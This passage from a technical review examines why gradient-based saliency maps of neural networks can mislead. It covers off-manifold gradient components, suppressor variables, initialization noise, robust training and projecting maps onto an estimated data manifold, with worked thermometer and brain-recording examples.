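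Whether to keep the off-manifold component therefore depends on the map's purpose. Someone testing a network's security would want to keep it, but Fong and Vedaldi wanted to explain a network's behaviour on normal images. They searched for the smallest part of a photograph whose deletion would stop the network from recognizing the object. The search sometimes found patterns that confused the network instead of deleting the object, such as fine swirls along the rim of a cup. They accepted that these patterns revealed something about the network, but restricted the search to smooth regions to avoid them.

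Gradients can also be useful without being interpreted as pictures. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes how Vonich and Hakim used gradients through the neural weather model GraphCast to adjust the starting conditions of its forecasts, which reduced ten-day forecast errors by 86%. The adjustments may have corrected mistakes in the weather records, but adjustments that only suited this model could also have reduced its errors.

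### Modified rules and unrealistic references

The argument is about gradients, and most modified backpropagation rules don't compute the model's gradient. One can still split a modified map into a part tangent to the data manifold and a part that points off it, but neither part reliably predicts how the output would change if the input changed.

A modified map can lie close to the tangent space without explaining the decision. For example, adding a faint copy of a photograph to itself is a realistic change, because it only makes the photograph slightly brighter or increases its contrast. Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the photograph, so its maps may point in realistic directions for that reason alone. Moving them closer to the manifold would not restore the class information they lose.

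DeepLIFT measures a finite change from a reference input, so its scores depend on whether the reference is realistic. *Enhanced Integrated Gradients* argues that a reference is appealing because people explain a difference between two things by pointing to what is present in one and absent from the other. This works best when the reference could actually occur. An all-zero reference for DNA could not, because it has no letter at any position.

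For DNA, a reference that satisfies the constraint has the same effect as the gradient correction. Suppose a linear model has weights (5, 4, 4, 3) at a position that holds an A. With an all-zero reference, the position scores 5. With a reference in which each letter has a frequency of ¼, the four numbers change by ¾, −¼, −¼ and −¼, and their contributions are 3.75, −1, −1 and −0.75. These add up to 1, the same score as the corrected gradient gives. The part of the gradient that points to impossible changes cancels because the four changes add up to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues used average letter frequencies and shuffled sequences as references for DNA, and both satisfy the constraint.

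Inputs that move together remain a problem for DeepLIFT even when the reference is realistic. If the two temperatures rise from a reference of (0, 0) to (1, 1), both the reference and the input are realistic. DeepLIFT gives scores of (3, −2) for the model 3x₁ − 2x₂ and (½, ½) for the model that averages the temperatures, even though the two models agree on every realistic input. Both pairs of scores add up to 1, so it is safer to add up the scores of elements that move together than to interpret each score separately.

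Integrated Gradients also depends on the inputs between the reference and the actual input, which Essafouri and colleagues warn may be physically meaningless. A more realistic reference can make these intermediate inputs less realistic. If the reference is a black image, they are darker copies of the actual photograph, but if it is another photograph, they are overlays of the two. DeepLIFT avoids these intermediate images because it uses only the reference and the actual input.

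### A misleading map without impossible changes

A gradient map can mislead even when every combination of input values can occur. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two channels of a brain recording:

x₁ = signal + noise
x₂ = noise

The signal might indicate what a person is doing, and the noise might be their heartbeat. Since the signal and the noise vary independently, the data fill the whole two-dimensional space and the gradient has no off-manifold component. The best model computes x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal exactly. Its weights are (1, −1), so a map of absolute values marks both channels equally, although x₂ contains no signal.

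The score of −1 for x₂ is correct and describes a possible change. If x₂ rises by 1 while x₁ stays the same, the noise must have risen by 1 and the signal fallen by 1, so the output should fall by 1. If only the noise rises, both channels rise together and the output doesn't change. But it is a mistake to treat a large weight as evidence that the channel contains the signal. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who made this mistake could cut the wrong part of the brain. In another of their examples, the channel without the signal had twice the weight of the other. Its correlation with the correct answer was only 0.04, but including it raised the model's correlation from 0.83 to 0.92.

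*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) applies this analysis to saliency maps and calls the unwanted part of the input the distractor. The distractor largely determines the weights. If the noise were twice as strong in x₂, the best weights would be (1, −½), even though the signal would be unchanged. Guided Backpropagation and the deconvnet both reduce to the gradient in a linear model, so they show the same weights. In the original example, a signal of 1 and noise of 5 give the input (6, 5), and gradient times input and DeepLIFT with a zero reference both give (6, −5).

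Excitation Backpropagation gives (1, 0) here. This correctly locates the signal, but only because the weight of x₂ is negative. In the example where the channel without the signal has twice the weight, both weights are positive, so that channel would receive part of the score whenever its value was positive.

To locate the signal, Kindermans and colleagues estimate a pattern from the data, which shows how each input varies with the output:

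pattern = covariance of the input with the output / variance of the output

In the two-channel example, only x₁ varies with the output, so the pattern is (1, 0). PatternNet replaces the weights with patterns in the backward pass, and PatternAttribution replaces them with the product of weight and pattern. For units with a ReLU, both methods estimate separate patterns for inputs that turn the unit on and inputs that leave it off.

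They tested this on VGG-16 by removing the estimated signal from each unit's input and measuring how much information about the unit's output remained. In the higher layers, removing the part along the weights was hardly better than removing a random direction, while removing the part along the learned patterns left much less information. They also blanked out 9-by-9-pixel patches of photographs, starting with those each method ranked most important. The class probability fell fastest with the separate patterns for ReLUs. But the simpler version with one pattern per unit, which solves the linear example perfectly, did worse than a map based on the weights, so a method that is correct for linear models may not work well for deep networks. PatternAttribution was also among the methods that Sixt and colleagues found to ignore the later layers.

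More recent work calls an input such as x₂ a suppressor variable, because a model uses it to suppress noise in other inputs. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Since normal blood pressure varies with age, a model may need age to interpret the reading. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation all give suppressors nonzero scores. Tests that remove inputs don't reveal the problem, because removing a suppressor makes the model worse. The paper proposes that an input should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the correct answer. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) had already used this definition.

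This requirement suits someone looking for the cause of a disease better than someone studying a model. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that variables can together provide information that none provides alone. In the two-channel example, x₂ by itself reveals nothing about the signal, but x₁ and x₂ together determine it exactly. A map that gave x₂ a score of zero would correctly show where the signal is but hide half of the model's calculation.

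*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether saliency maps of photographs distinguish informative inputs from suppressors. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and the third had no watermark. The networks trained on the first version clearly relied on the watermark. Their accuracy score, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class.

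The maps showed little of this difference. The deconvnet, Integrated Gradients, two versions of relevance propagation and a gradient-based estimate of Shapley values all highlighted the watermark, whichever photographs the network had learned from. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the watermark's share of the scores, while its role in training explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues concluded that the maps mainly reflect how conspicuous a feature is. However, they took absolute values, which removed any difference in sign, and a network can respond to a watermark even if its training images had none. The networks trained without watermarks scored slightly lower when half of the test images had one, at 0.87 instead of 0.90. Some of the highlighting may therefore have been faithful, even though it didn't show which networks had learned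 to use the watermark as a clue.

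## Why training leaves much of the gradient undetermined

The argument about impossible changes assumes that training determines a model's behaviour mainly along realistic directions. Ordinary training compares a network's outputs with the correct answers and doesn't directly constrain the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the input. Smilkov and colleagues remarked that there is therefore no reason to expect these derivatives to vary smoothly. Realistic inputs near a training example constrain the slope between the example and those inputs, because the network has to get them right too, but nothing comparable constrains the slope in directions that contain no realistic inputs.

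### Functions that agree on all the data

If two thermometers always agree, like the neighbouring points on the weather map, the functions x₁ and 51x₁ − 50x₂ give the same output for every reading, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (51, −50). The readings can vary only along the direction (1, 1), and both gradients have the same projection onto it, (0.5, 0.5). The gradients can still differ this much because the data do not constrain the remaining parts, (0.5, −0.5) and (50.5, −50.5).

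The same is true of any smooth function known only on a manifold: one can extend it to the surrounding space with any slope perpendicular to the manifold. For an input x near the manifold, let p be the nearest point on it, and define

F(x) = f(p) + v·(x − p)

where f is the known function and v is any list of numbers. On the manifold, x equals p and the second term is zero, so F agrees with f. But the gradient of F there is the tangent part of f's gradient plus the perpendicular part of v. With f as the shared temperature and v = (50.5, −50.5), the formula gives 51x₁ − 50x₂. Researchers have also built image classifiers with nearly equal outputs and very different maps.

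Even a perfect classifier's gradient would not be fully determined. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, point out that the best possible classifier compares how likely each class is to produce the input. Off the data manifold, every class has a probability of zero, so the comparison is undefined.

Real thermometers disagree slightly, which constrains the slope. If the first reads 20.01 degrees and the second reads 20, the function 51x₁ − 50x₂ gives 20.51, and training would penalize that error. Camera noise could constrain an image classifier in the same way, but only weakly if the noise is faint.

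### What remains of the starting weights

In a linear model of the two thermometers, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the slope that training reaches depends on the random starting weights. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input. The inputs are equal, so both weights change by the same amount and the difference between them stays at its starting value. If the weights start at (0.3, −0.5), training adds 0.6 to each, giving (0.9, 0.1). The trained model fits the data exactly, but its map shows the first thermometer as nine times as important as the second.

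Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer. They assumed that the data lie on a flat subspace and that training changes only the first layer's weights. The parts of those weights perpendicular to the subspace then keep their starting values. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) notes the same fact for networks trained on regression. With standard random starting weights, the perpendicular part of the gradient almost certainly has a length of at least

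√(kℓ / 2md)

where d is the number of inputs, ℓ is the number of dimensions the data leave unused, m is the number of hidden units and k is the number that are on. With 1,000 inputs, data in a 100-dimensional subspace and half of the units on, the bound is about 0.47. A step of length 1 in the steepest unrealistic direction would initially change the output by at least that much, while an input whose values are around 1 has a length of about 32. Melamed and colleagues also proved that, when the unused dimensions far outnumber the hidden units, a small change perpendicular to the data can reverse the network's answer.

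Starting with smaller weights reduces this leftover slope, and so does L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights during training. In the thermometer model, this penalty would bring the weights close to (0.5, 0.5).

Photographs don't lie exactly on a flat subspace. In CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 numbers each, Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variation. The images still vary a little along the other directions, so training can change the corresponding weights, though probably slowly. The evidence is mixed on whether much of the starting randomness survives in practice. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) tested whether leftover randomness explains the poor quality of gradient maps on image benchmarks, and concluded that the starting weights have little influence on the gradient after training.

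Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, found that gradients differed greatly between networks trained on the same task. They trained 30 copies of ResNet18 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, each from different random weights, and all reached an accuracy between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each photograph, they divided the length of the average gradient by the total standard deviation across networks. The mean ratio was 0.59, so the variation was about 70% larger than the average gradient. If the variation is independent between networks, two of their gradient maps would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.26. In some cases, the highlighted area in one network's map hardly overlapped with that in the average map. Maps from DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad also varied between networks, to differing degrees.

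When Woerl and colleagues gave every network the same starting weights, the ratio rose only from 0.69 to 0.83, so much of the variation must come from other random choices, such as the order of the training images. This makes the two findings easier to reconcile. The experiment doesn't show how much of the variation lies off the manifold, because networks with the same accuracy can also respond differently to realistic changes.

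Averaging the maps of tens of networks removed most of the variation. The average helps someone studying the data, but it doesn't describe any single network. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) similarly says that a map specific to one training run helps to debug the resulting network but is a poor guide to the phenomenon the network was trained on.

### Adding the same function to every logit

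A classifier's logits have another freedom, which exists even along realistic directions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that one can add the same function g(x) to every logit without changing any probability. The softmax computes the probability of class i as

exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

where fᵢ is the logit of class i. Adding g multiplies the numerator and the denominator by exp(g), which cancels. But the gradient of every logit changes by the gradient of g. This table shows the effect of adding 10x₁ − 10x₂ to the logits of a classifier with two inputs and three classes.

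| Class | Original gradient | Gradient after the addition | Either gradient minus the class average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (2, 0) | (12, −10) | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (10, −9) | (−1, 1) |
| C | (1, −1) | (11, −11) | (0, −1) |

The original map for class A marks only the first input, and the new one marks both almost equally, although the classifier's probabilities are the same. Projecting the gradient onto the tangent space wouldn't help, because g can also vary along the manifold.

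Subtracting the average over all classes does solve the problem. The average gradient changes from (1, 0) to (11, −10), by exactly as much as each class's gradient, so the difference stays the same. Shrikumar and colleagues advised the same subtraction for DeepLIFT's scores. The gradient of the log-probability also removes g, because it subtracts an average in which each class counts in proportion to its probability:

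gradient of log pᵢ = gradient of fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ × (gradient of fⱼ)

Its disadvantage is that it shrinks toward zero as the probability of class i approaches 1. A third option is to subtract the gradient of one rival class, which explains why the network scores one class above the other. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (Mangla, Singh and Balasubramanian, 2020) shows that the smallest input change that switches the prediction from one class to the other lies along this difference, if the logits are approximately linear near the input.

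Srinivas and Fleuret's observation is a strong objection to Simonyan and colleagues' choice of the logit over the probability. The gradient of a single logit correctly describes how that logit responds to small changes in the input, but the logit alone doesn't determine the classifier's prediction.

Srinivas and Fleuret then asked why logit gradients show any structure at all. A logit can be interpreted as the logarithm of a probability density, which measures how common an image is among images of the logit's class. Under this interpretation, the shared function g corresponds to how common the image is overall, regardless of class. They proposed that saliency maps look meaningful when these implicit densities resemble those of real images.

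To test this, they trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Some versions had an additional training objective that improved or worsened the match with real images, and another had a penalty on the length of the gradient. They replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest with the image's average value and measured the network's accuracy. The maps from the versions with a better match or a gradient penalty did best, and those from the version with a worse match did worst. The improved maps also identified unimportant pixels for the standard network better than its own gradients did. This suggests that the maps had become better at locating the object, which is useful for any competent classifier, but it is weak evidence that they explain a particular network's reasoning.

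Bordt and colleagues connected this idea to the data manifold. Just off the manifold, the density of real images can fall very steeply, which gives the gradient a large part perpendicular to the manifold. In their simplified model, this part is the same for every class, so dividing each class's density by the overall density removes it. Subtracting a class average from the logits similarly removes any perpendicular slope that all classes share, but not one that differs between classes.

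### Perfect accuracy with perpendicular gradients

A network can classify new inputs well without having a gradient close to the tangent space. Bordt and colleagues proved this by constructing data for which a classifier with zero test error has a gradient inside the tangent space for about half of the inputs and perpendicular to it for the other half. The classifier is an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, and it separates the classes with the largest possible margin, which training on such problems tends to favour.

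Suppose, for example, that the inputs lie on the outline of a square centred at zero and their class depends on the sign of x₁, with a small gap between the classes. The best classifier uses only x₁, so its gradient always points along (1, 0). This direction runs along the outline on the horizontal sides but is perpendicular to it on the vertical sides, where a small step that stays on the outline changes only x₂. The proof uses a longer closed path that works in any number of dimensions and runs along the first coordinate for half its length.

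The theorem shows that good generalization doesn't guarantee alignment, but not how often models generalize well without it on real images. The example is also hard to reconcile with Bordt and colleagues' proposal that alignment makes maps explanatory. The map (1, 0) correctly shows that only x₁ determines the class, and it is as easy to read on the vertical sides as on the horizontal ones. Its perpendicular slope comes from training, not the starting weights, because the other class lies in that direction.

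### Alignment rises early and then falls

Bordt and colleagues also measured the gradient's tangent fraction during training on MNIST32, their set of generated digits with a known manifold. This fraction is the length of the gradient's tangent part divided by the length of the whole gradient. At the start, it was about 0.1, no higher than for a random direction. It rose rapidly during the first steps, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely.

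The fall is hard to explain by leftover starting weights alone. If the perpendicular part had stayed fixed while training strengthened the tangent part, the fraction would have kept rising, so training must have increased the perpendicular part relative to the tangent part. This may be because the manifold of digits is curved, so a change that helps the network classify one image can point off the manifold at another. It may also be because, once the network has learned the common patterns, it fits the remaining examples using whatever directions are available.

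In another experiment, they trained a network on random labels and concluded that it still learned some properties of the manifold, which it could only have learned from the images. A well-aligned gradient therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned anything about the classes.

### Why robust training helps

Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small changes by training it on inputs altered to increase its error. On MNIST32, it raised the average tangent fraction from 0.31 to 0.68, so the realistic part grew from roughly 10% to 46% of the gradient's squared length. The fraction also rose on the other datasets that Bordt and colleagues tested, and adversarial training prevented the drop that occurred late in ordinary training.

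People can often recognize parts of objects more easily in the gradients of such networks, which are called perceptually aligned gradients. Srinivas and colleagues explain them by off-manifold robustness, meaning that unrealistic changes to the input affect the output less than realistic ones. They proved that, for very small random noise, the off-manifold part of the noise causes a share of the output's squared change equal to the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length. Both shares are 99.99% for the thermometer function 51x₁ − 50x₂, 50% for x₁, and zero for the average of the two readings.

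It is less obvious why robust training should reduce unrealistic sensitivity in particular, since its methods treat all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues' explanation is clearest for a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, which splits into two parts:

penalty = λ × (squared length on the manifold + squared length off the manifold)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A network needs some sensitivity to realistic changes to tell the classes apart, so reducing the on-manifold part eventually makes its answers worse. Reducing the off-manifold part costs nothing on realistic inputs. Among the thermometer functions that fit the data, the squared length is 5,101 for 51x₁ − 50x₂, 1 for x₁ and ½ for the average, so the penalty favours the average.

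Srinivas and colleagues tested this prediction with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, using an autoencoder to estimate the manifold. With little or no robust training, random changes off the manifold affected the output more than changes along it. As they strengthened the training, the off-manifold effect fell while the on-manifold effect stayed about the same. Beyond a certain point, the on-manifold effect fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. Three kinds of robust training gave the same pattern.

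They also compared the networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned which changes make a picture more realistic. The resemblance was greatest at intermediate levels of robustness and declined when the training was too strong. This supports their account of why the maps look natural, but the resemblance doesn't show that a map explains the classifier's decision.

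Robust training may also direct the gradient toward the informative part of an image. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* used images with a digit in one half and an uninformative square in the other. The gradients of robust networks highlighted the digit and suppressed the square, but those of standard networks did not. Srinivas and colleagues got a similar result with the letter A as the uninformative part. The adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter, relative to noise on the digit, than the standard one.

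They also argued that the gradient of an ideal classifier is zero wherever the input is statistically independent of the class, but their proof requires that part of the input to be independent of the rest within each class too. The added letter meets this condition, but the background of a photograph may not. Suppressor variables don't meet it, such as the noise channel in the brain recording, which is independent of the signal but has a derivative of −1 in the best model.

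### The costs of robust training

The main drawback is lower accuracy. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compares standard training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with feature-map smoothing, which adds a blurred copy of a layer's feature maps back to the originals. The blurring is meant to prevent abrupt changes inside the network from making the gradient fluctuate. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and the instability of the gradient map. Instability measures how much the map changes relative to how much the logits change, and lower is better.

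| Dataset and measure | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion MNIST, accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Fashion MNIST, instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette, instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

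Adversarial training concentrated the scores on fewer pixels and made the maps change less when random noise was added to the image. But the maps changed more relative to the logits, and smoothing only partly reversed this. Some of the increase may come from the measure, because a robust network's logits change less, so the same change in the map produces a larger ratio. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, smoothing lowered accuracy by another four points.

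Gentler methods can reduce accuracy less. In Srinivas and Fleuret's experiment, penalizing the gradient's length reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 76.6%, while the objective that directly improved the match with real images reduced it to 72.2%.

Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps from all three networks to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated their trust in the model's classification from 1 to 5, and the ratings averaged 2.02 for standard training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing. Clearer maps made the other networks seem more trustworthy, even though the standard networks were about ten percentage points more accurate on the two datasets the students saw.

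Robust training also doesn't help explain a network that is already in use, because it produces a different network. The new network's map may be easier to read because that network responds to different features.

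## Maps restricted to realistic changes

Researchers can restrict a network's saliency map to changes that a real input could undergo, without training a different network. If people can interpret only realistic changes, such a map should be easier to read. A user study gives some support for this, but it tested whether maps looked structured, not whether people understood the network better. The main difficulty is that the method needs a model of what is realistic, so the map depends on that model as well as on the network.

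### Measuring the realistic part of a map

Bordt and colleagues estimated the data manifold with a variational autoencoder. Its decoder turns a compressed latent code of k numbers into an image with d pixel values. A slight change to one of these k numbers moves the decoded image in a particular direction, which backpropagation through the decoder can compute. The k directions found this way span the tangent space.

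To make the MNIST32 digits, they decoded random latent codes and labelled the resulting images with an additional classifier. This doesn't work for photographs, because autoencoders with short latent codes don't generate convincing ones. For most of the other datasets, they passed the real images through an autoencoder and trained a classifier on the reconstructions. The results therefore apply to networks trained on simplified images.

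The tangent fraction is the length of a map's tangent part divided by the length of the whole map. For the two thermometers that always agree, a decoder would turn one latent temperature z into (z, z), so the only tangent direction is (1, 1). The gradient of 3x₁ − 2x₂ has length 3.61 and its tangent part has length 0.71, so the tangent fraction is 0.20. The fraction is 0.71 for the model x₁ and 1 for the average of the two readings.

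On average, a random direction has k/d of its squared length in the tangent space, so its tangent fraction is about √(k/d). This gives the baseline of 0.1 on MNIST32.

Bordt and colleagues compared the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input on six datasets. For each dataset, the table gives the baseline that follows from its dimensions and the method with the highest average tangent fraction.

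| Dataset | k | d | √(k/d) | Most aligned method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST32 | 10 | 1,024 | 0.10 | Gradient times input |
| MNIST256, the same digits enlarged | 10 | 65,536 | 0.01 | not stated |
| EMNIST128, letters and digits | not stated | 16,384 | not stated | SmoothGrad |
| CIFAR-10 | 144 | 3,072 | 0.22 | Gradient times input |
| Chest X-rays | 7,168 | 57,344 | 0.35 | SmoothGrad |
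| Retinal photographs | 6,272 | 150,528 | 0.20 | SmoothGrad |

They report that all four methods beat the random baseline on every dataset and that the plain gradient had the lowest tangent fraction. On MNIST32, the average fraction was 0.31 for the gradient and 0.40 for gradient times input. Even for gradient times input, then, only about 16% of the map's squared length was in the tangent space of the manifold.

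Two inconsistencies in the paper weaken the general claim. It says that SmoothGrad improved on the gradient on every dataset, but later reports no improvement on MNIST32. It also gives a random baseline of 0.20 for the chest X-rays, although the stated dimensions give 0.35. The plot for that dataset extends only to 0.40, so those maps may have scored barely above chance.

The ranking on MNIST32 was fairly stable. When Bordt and colleagues repeated the whole process ten times, gradient times input usually came first, though in one repetition no method beat the gradient. Gradient times input probably leads because the digits have a black background. Multiplying by the pixel values removes the background scores, and background pixels that never change have no tangent component. If so, the improvement comes from the image and is little evidence about the network.

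### The three methods without a measurement

Bordt and colleagues tested only methods directly related to the gradient, so they have no results for Guided Backpropagation, Excitation Backpropagation or DeepLIFT. Nobody seems to have published tangent fractions for these methods since. There is indirect evidence about DeepLIFT, because its Rescale rule matches gradient times input or Integrated Gradients in some simple networks.

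For Guided Backpropagation, the closest measurement to the tangent fraction is by Zheng and colleagues, who computed the cosine similarity between a map and the input image. If a slightly brighter copy of an image is realistic, the image itself is a tangent direction, so the tangent fraction is at least the absolute value of the cosine similarity. Zheng and colleagues found a higher similarity in networks with random weights, so a guided map could have a high tangent fraction even if the network has learned nothing.

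The measure is harder to apply to Excitation Backpropagation because its usual map gives each location one non-negative score, not a change in colour. The result would depend on how someone converted the scores into pixel changes.

### What people preferred

To test whether alignment matters to people, Bordt and colleagues recruited 30 students, most of whom had no experience with machine learning. They told the students nothing about networks or explanations. Each student compared pairs of maps and could answer that the two were similar.

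| Comparison | Question | Chose the more aligned map | Chose the less aligned map | Similar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, gradient times input and gradient | Which better highlights the object? | 217 | 36 | 47 |
| MNIST32, tangent part and remaining part | Which is more structured? | 580 | 0 | 20 |
| MNIST32, two maps of the same image | Which is more structured? | 315 | 143 | 142 |

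In the last comparison, the average tangent fractions were 0.38 and 0.32, so people noticed even a small difference fairly often. But none of the questions tested whether a student could interpret a map. The instructions showed random dots as an example of an unstructured image and the letter A as a structured one, so a student could give the expected answer by looking for shapes.

The 580-to-0 result is the least informative about explanations. The decoder produces digits, so any combination of its tangent directions is made of digit-like strokes. Students might therefore have preferred the tangent part of a random map just as strongly.

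The CIFAR-10 question is closer to what a user wants from a map, but gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the photograph, which could help to show the object regardless of what the network used. The average tangent fractions also differed (0.43 and 0.27), so the study can't separate the effect of alignment from that of multiplying by the photograph.

In a shorter 2023 version of the paper, Bordt and colleagues replaced "structured and explanatory" with "perceptually-aligned" in their hypothesis about the maps. The narrower claim fits the evidence better. People prefer the look of maps closer to the manifold, but the study doesn't establish that people can read only realistic changes.

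Research on model inversion, in which an attacker uses a classifier to reconstruct images like those it was trained on, gives similar visual evidence. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) estimates tangent spaces with the autoencoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The autoencoder compresses a 64-by-64 colour image into 256 numbers. The gradients of the training error looked more structured as they aligned more closely with the tangent spaces, and the gradients of a face classifier trained to improve this alignment followed the features of the face more closely.

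### A digit and an irrelevant square

A map can also mark something irrelevant in a place where the network has learned to detect evidence. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, investigated this with BlockMNIST, their dataset of images that each contain a digit and an uninformative square. The digit, a 0 or a 1, determines the class and is equally likely to be in the top or bottom half of the image.

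Standard networks classified 99.99% of new images correctly, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their answers. Yet their gradient maps marked the square as well as the digit. When the researchers trained new networks on images with the digit always at the top, the maps marked only the digit. They concluded that the gradient for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage.

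A simplified version with ten inputs shows how this happens. In each example, one of the first five inputs is 1 or −1, which gives the class, and the other nine inputs are zero. A network can classify every example by adding up the first five inputs, but its gradient is then the same for all five, whichever one is nonzero. Shah and colleagues proved that a very wide network with one hidden layer behaves this way when it classifies with the largest possible margin.

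The leaked scores faithfully measure sensitivity, since the network's output would probably change if part of a digit appeared in the half with the square. But no image in the dataset has digits in both halves, so the scores describe an unrealistic change and don't explain why the network gave its answer.

Restricting the map to the tangent space should remove these scores if the square looks the same in every image, because no realistic small change would alter the square. The restriction might not remove them if the irrelevant object varied in shape. Bordt and colleagues mention BlockMNIST as a case where the tangent space would fail to identify the important features, but an object that varies in shape would be a better example.

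Shah and colleagues also examined maps from Guided Backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and occlusion, which covers patches of the image and measures the effect. All of these maps marked the square in standard networks, and those from layer-wise relevance propagation sometimes marked only the square. They did not test DeepLIFT or Excitation Backpropagation.

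### Projecting a map onto the tangent space

The most direct restriction keeps a map's tangent part and discards the rest. If J is the matrix whose columns are the decoder's k tangent directions and g is the gradient, the projected map is

J (JᵀJ)⁻¹ Jᵀg

The last part of the formula, Jᵀg, lists the derivatives of the network's output with respect to the latent numbers. The rest converts these derivatives into a map of the pixels. For the thermometer model 3x₁ − 2x₂, Jᵀg is 3 − 2 = 1 and JᵀJ is 2, so the map is (½, ½).

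Projecting the gradient loses no information about how the output responds to small realistic changes, because the discarded part doesn't affect that response. Models that give the same outputs everywhere on the manifold therefore have the same projected map.

On MNIST32, Bordt and colleagues found that the projected maps often marked plausible regions. For an image of a 3, the scores were negative where extra strokes would turn it into an 8. The discarded part consisted of scattered positive and negative spots.

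Projection can also protect against deliberate manipulation. Bordt and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers changed a model's explanations by altering its behaviour off the image manifold, and defended against this by projecting the explanations back. In the thermometer example, replacing the model x₁ with 51x₁ − 50x₂ would change the gradient from (1, 0) to (51, −50) but leave the projected map at (½, ½).

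A drawback of this defence is that the projected map gives the second thermometer half of the score, even though the model x₁ doesn't use it. The map correctly shows that the output rises when both readings rise, but it can't show which reading the model uses.

The quality of the manifold estimate also limits this method. An autoencoder with too few latent numbers leaves out real variation, such as fine texture, so projection removes evidence based on it. With too many, the tangent space includes almost every direction and projection removes almost nothing. Bordt and colleagues note that the best autoencoders for generating images need very large latent codes, with k close to d.

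### Searching for realistic edits

Other methods search for an edit to the image that changes the network's answer and use the location of the edit as the map. An unrestricted search tends to find adversarial examples, so each method limits the edits it can make.

Fong and Vedaldi's search for the smallest effective deletion uses a mask, which marks the parts of a photograph to replace with a blurred copy, for example. The search minimizes the sum of three quantities:

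class score after the deletion + λ₁ × area deleted + λ₂ × roughness of the mask

The last term keeps the mask smooth, so the mask can't outline a thin object precisely. The method needs no model of real photographs, but a photograph with a blurred patch isn't quite realistic.

Elliott and colleagues limit how far an edit to the image can change the network's own intermediate activations, so their method needs no separate image generator. The limit improved pointing game results only modestly. However, a network's intermediate layers may not distinguish realistic from unrealistic changes as a person would.

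Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) use the activations more directly in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. During the search, they set the gradient to zero wherever the edit would activate a unit more strongly than the original image does. The edit can therefore remove evidence that the network found in the original image but can't create new evidence. This method doesn't require a smooth mask, so its maps can show edges and other fine details.

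A generative model can impose a stronger restriction by filling a deleted region with plausible content. If someone deletes an elephant, the model might fill the space with grass and trees, which looks more like a real photograph than a blurred patch does. The effect on the classifier depends on what the model generates. It might draw another elephant because one fits the surroundings, and the classifier's output would stay the same even though the original elephant was important.

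A generative model can also edit the whole image. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) combines such edits with attribution. The search for an edit follows the derivatives with respect to the latent code, Jᵀg, instead of the pixels, so every step produces an image that the decoder can generate. For the models 3x₁ − 2x₂ and x₁, the search would lower both temperatures equally, avoiding the unrealistic shortcut described earlier. But for x₁, half of the edit would again change a reading that the model does not use.

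### Integrated Gradients along the manifold

Sarpong and Commey note that the straight line used by Integrated Gradients may fit the data manifold poorly. In *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a path through the images that a variational autoencoder can generate. They encode the baseline and the input, then look for the path between the two latent codes that is shortest when decoded into images. Along one such path, a dog's nose appeared first and the rest of its face formed around it, whereas the straight line brightened all the pixels together.

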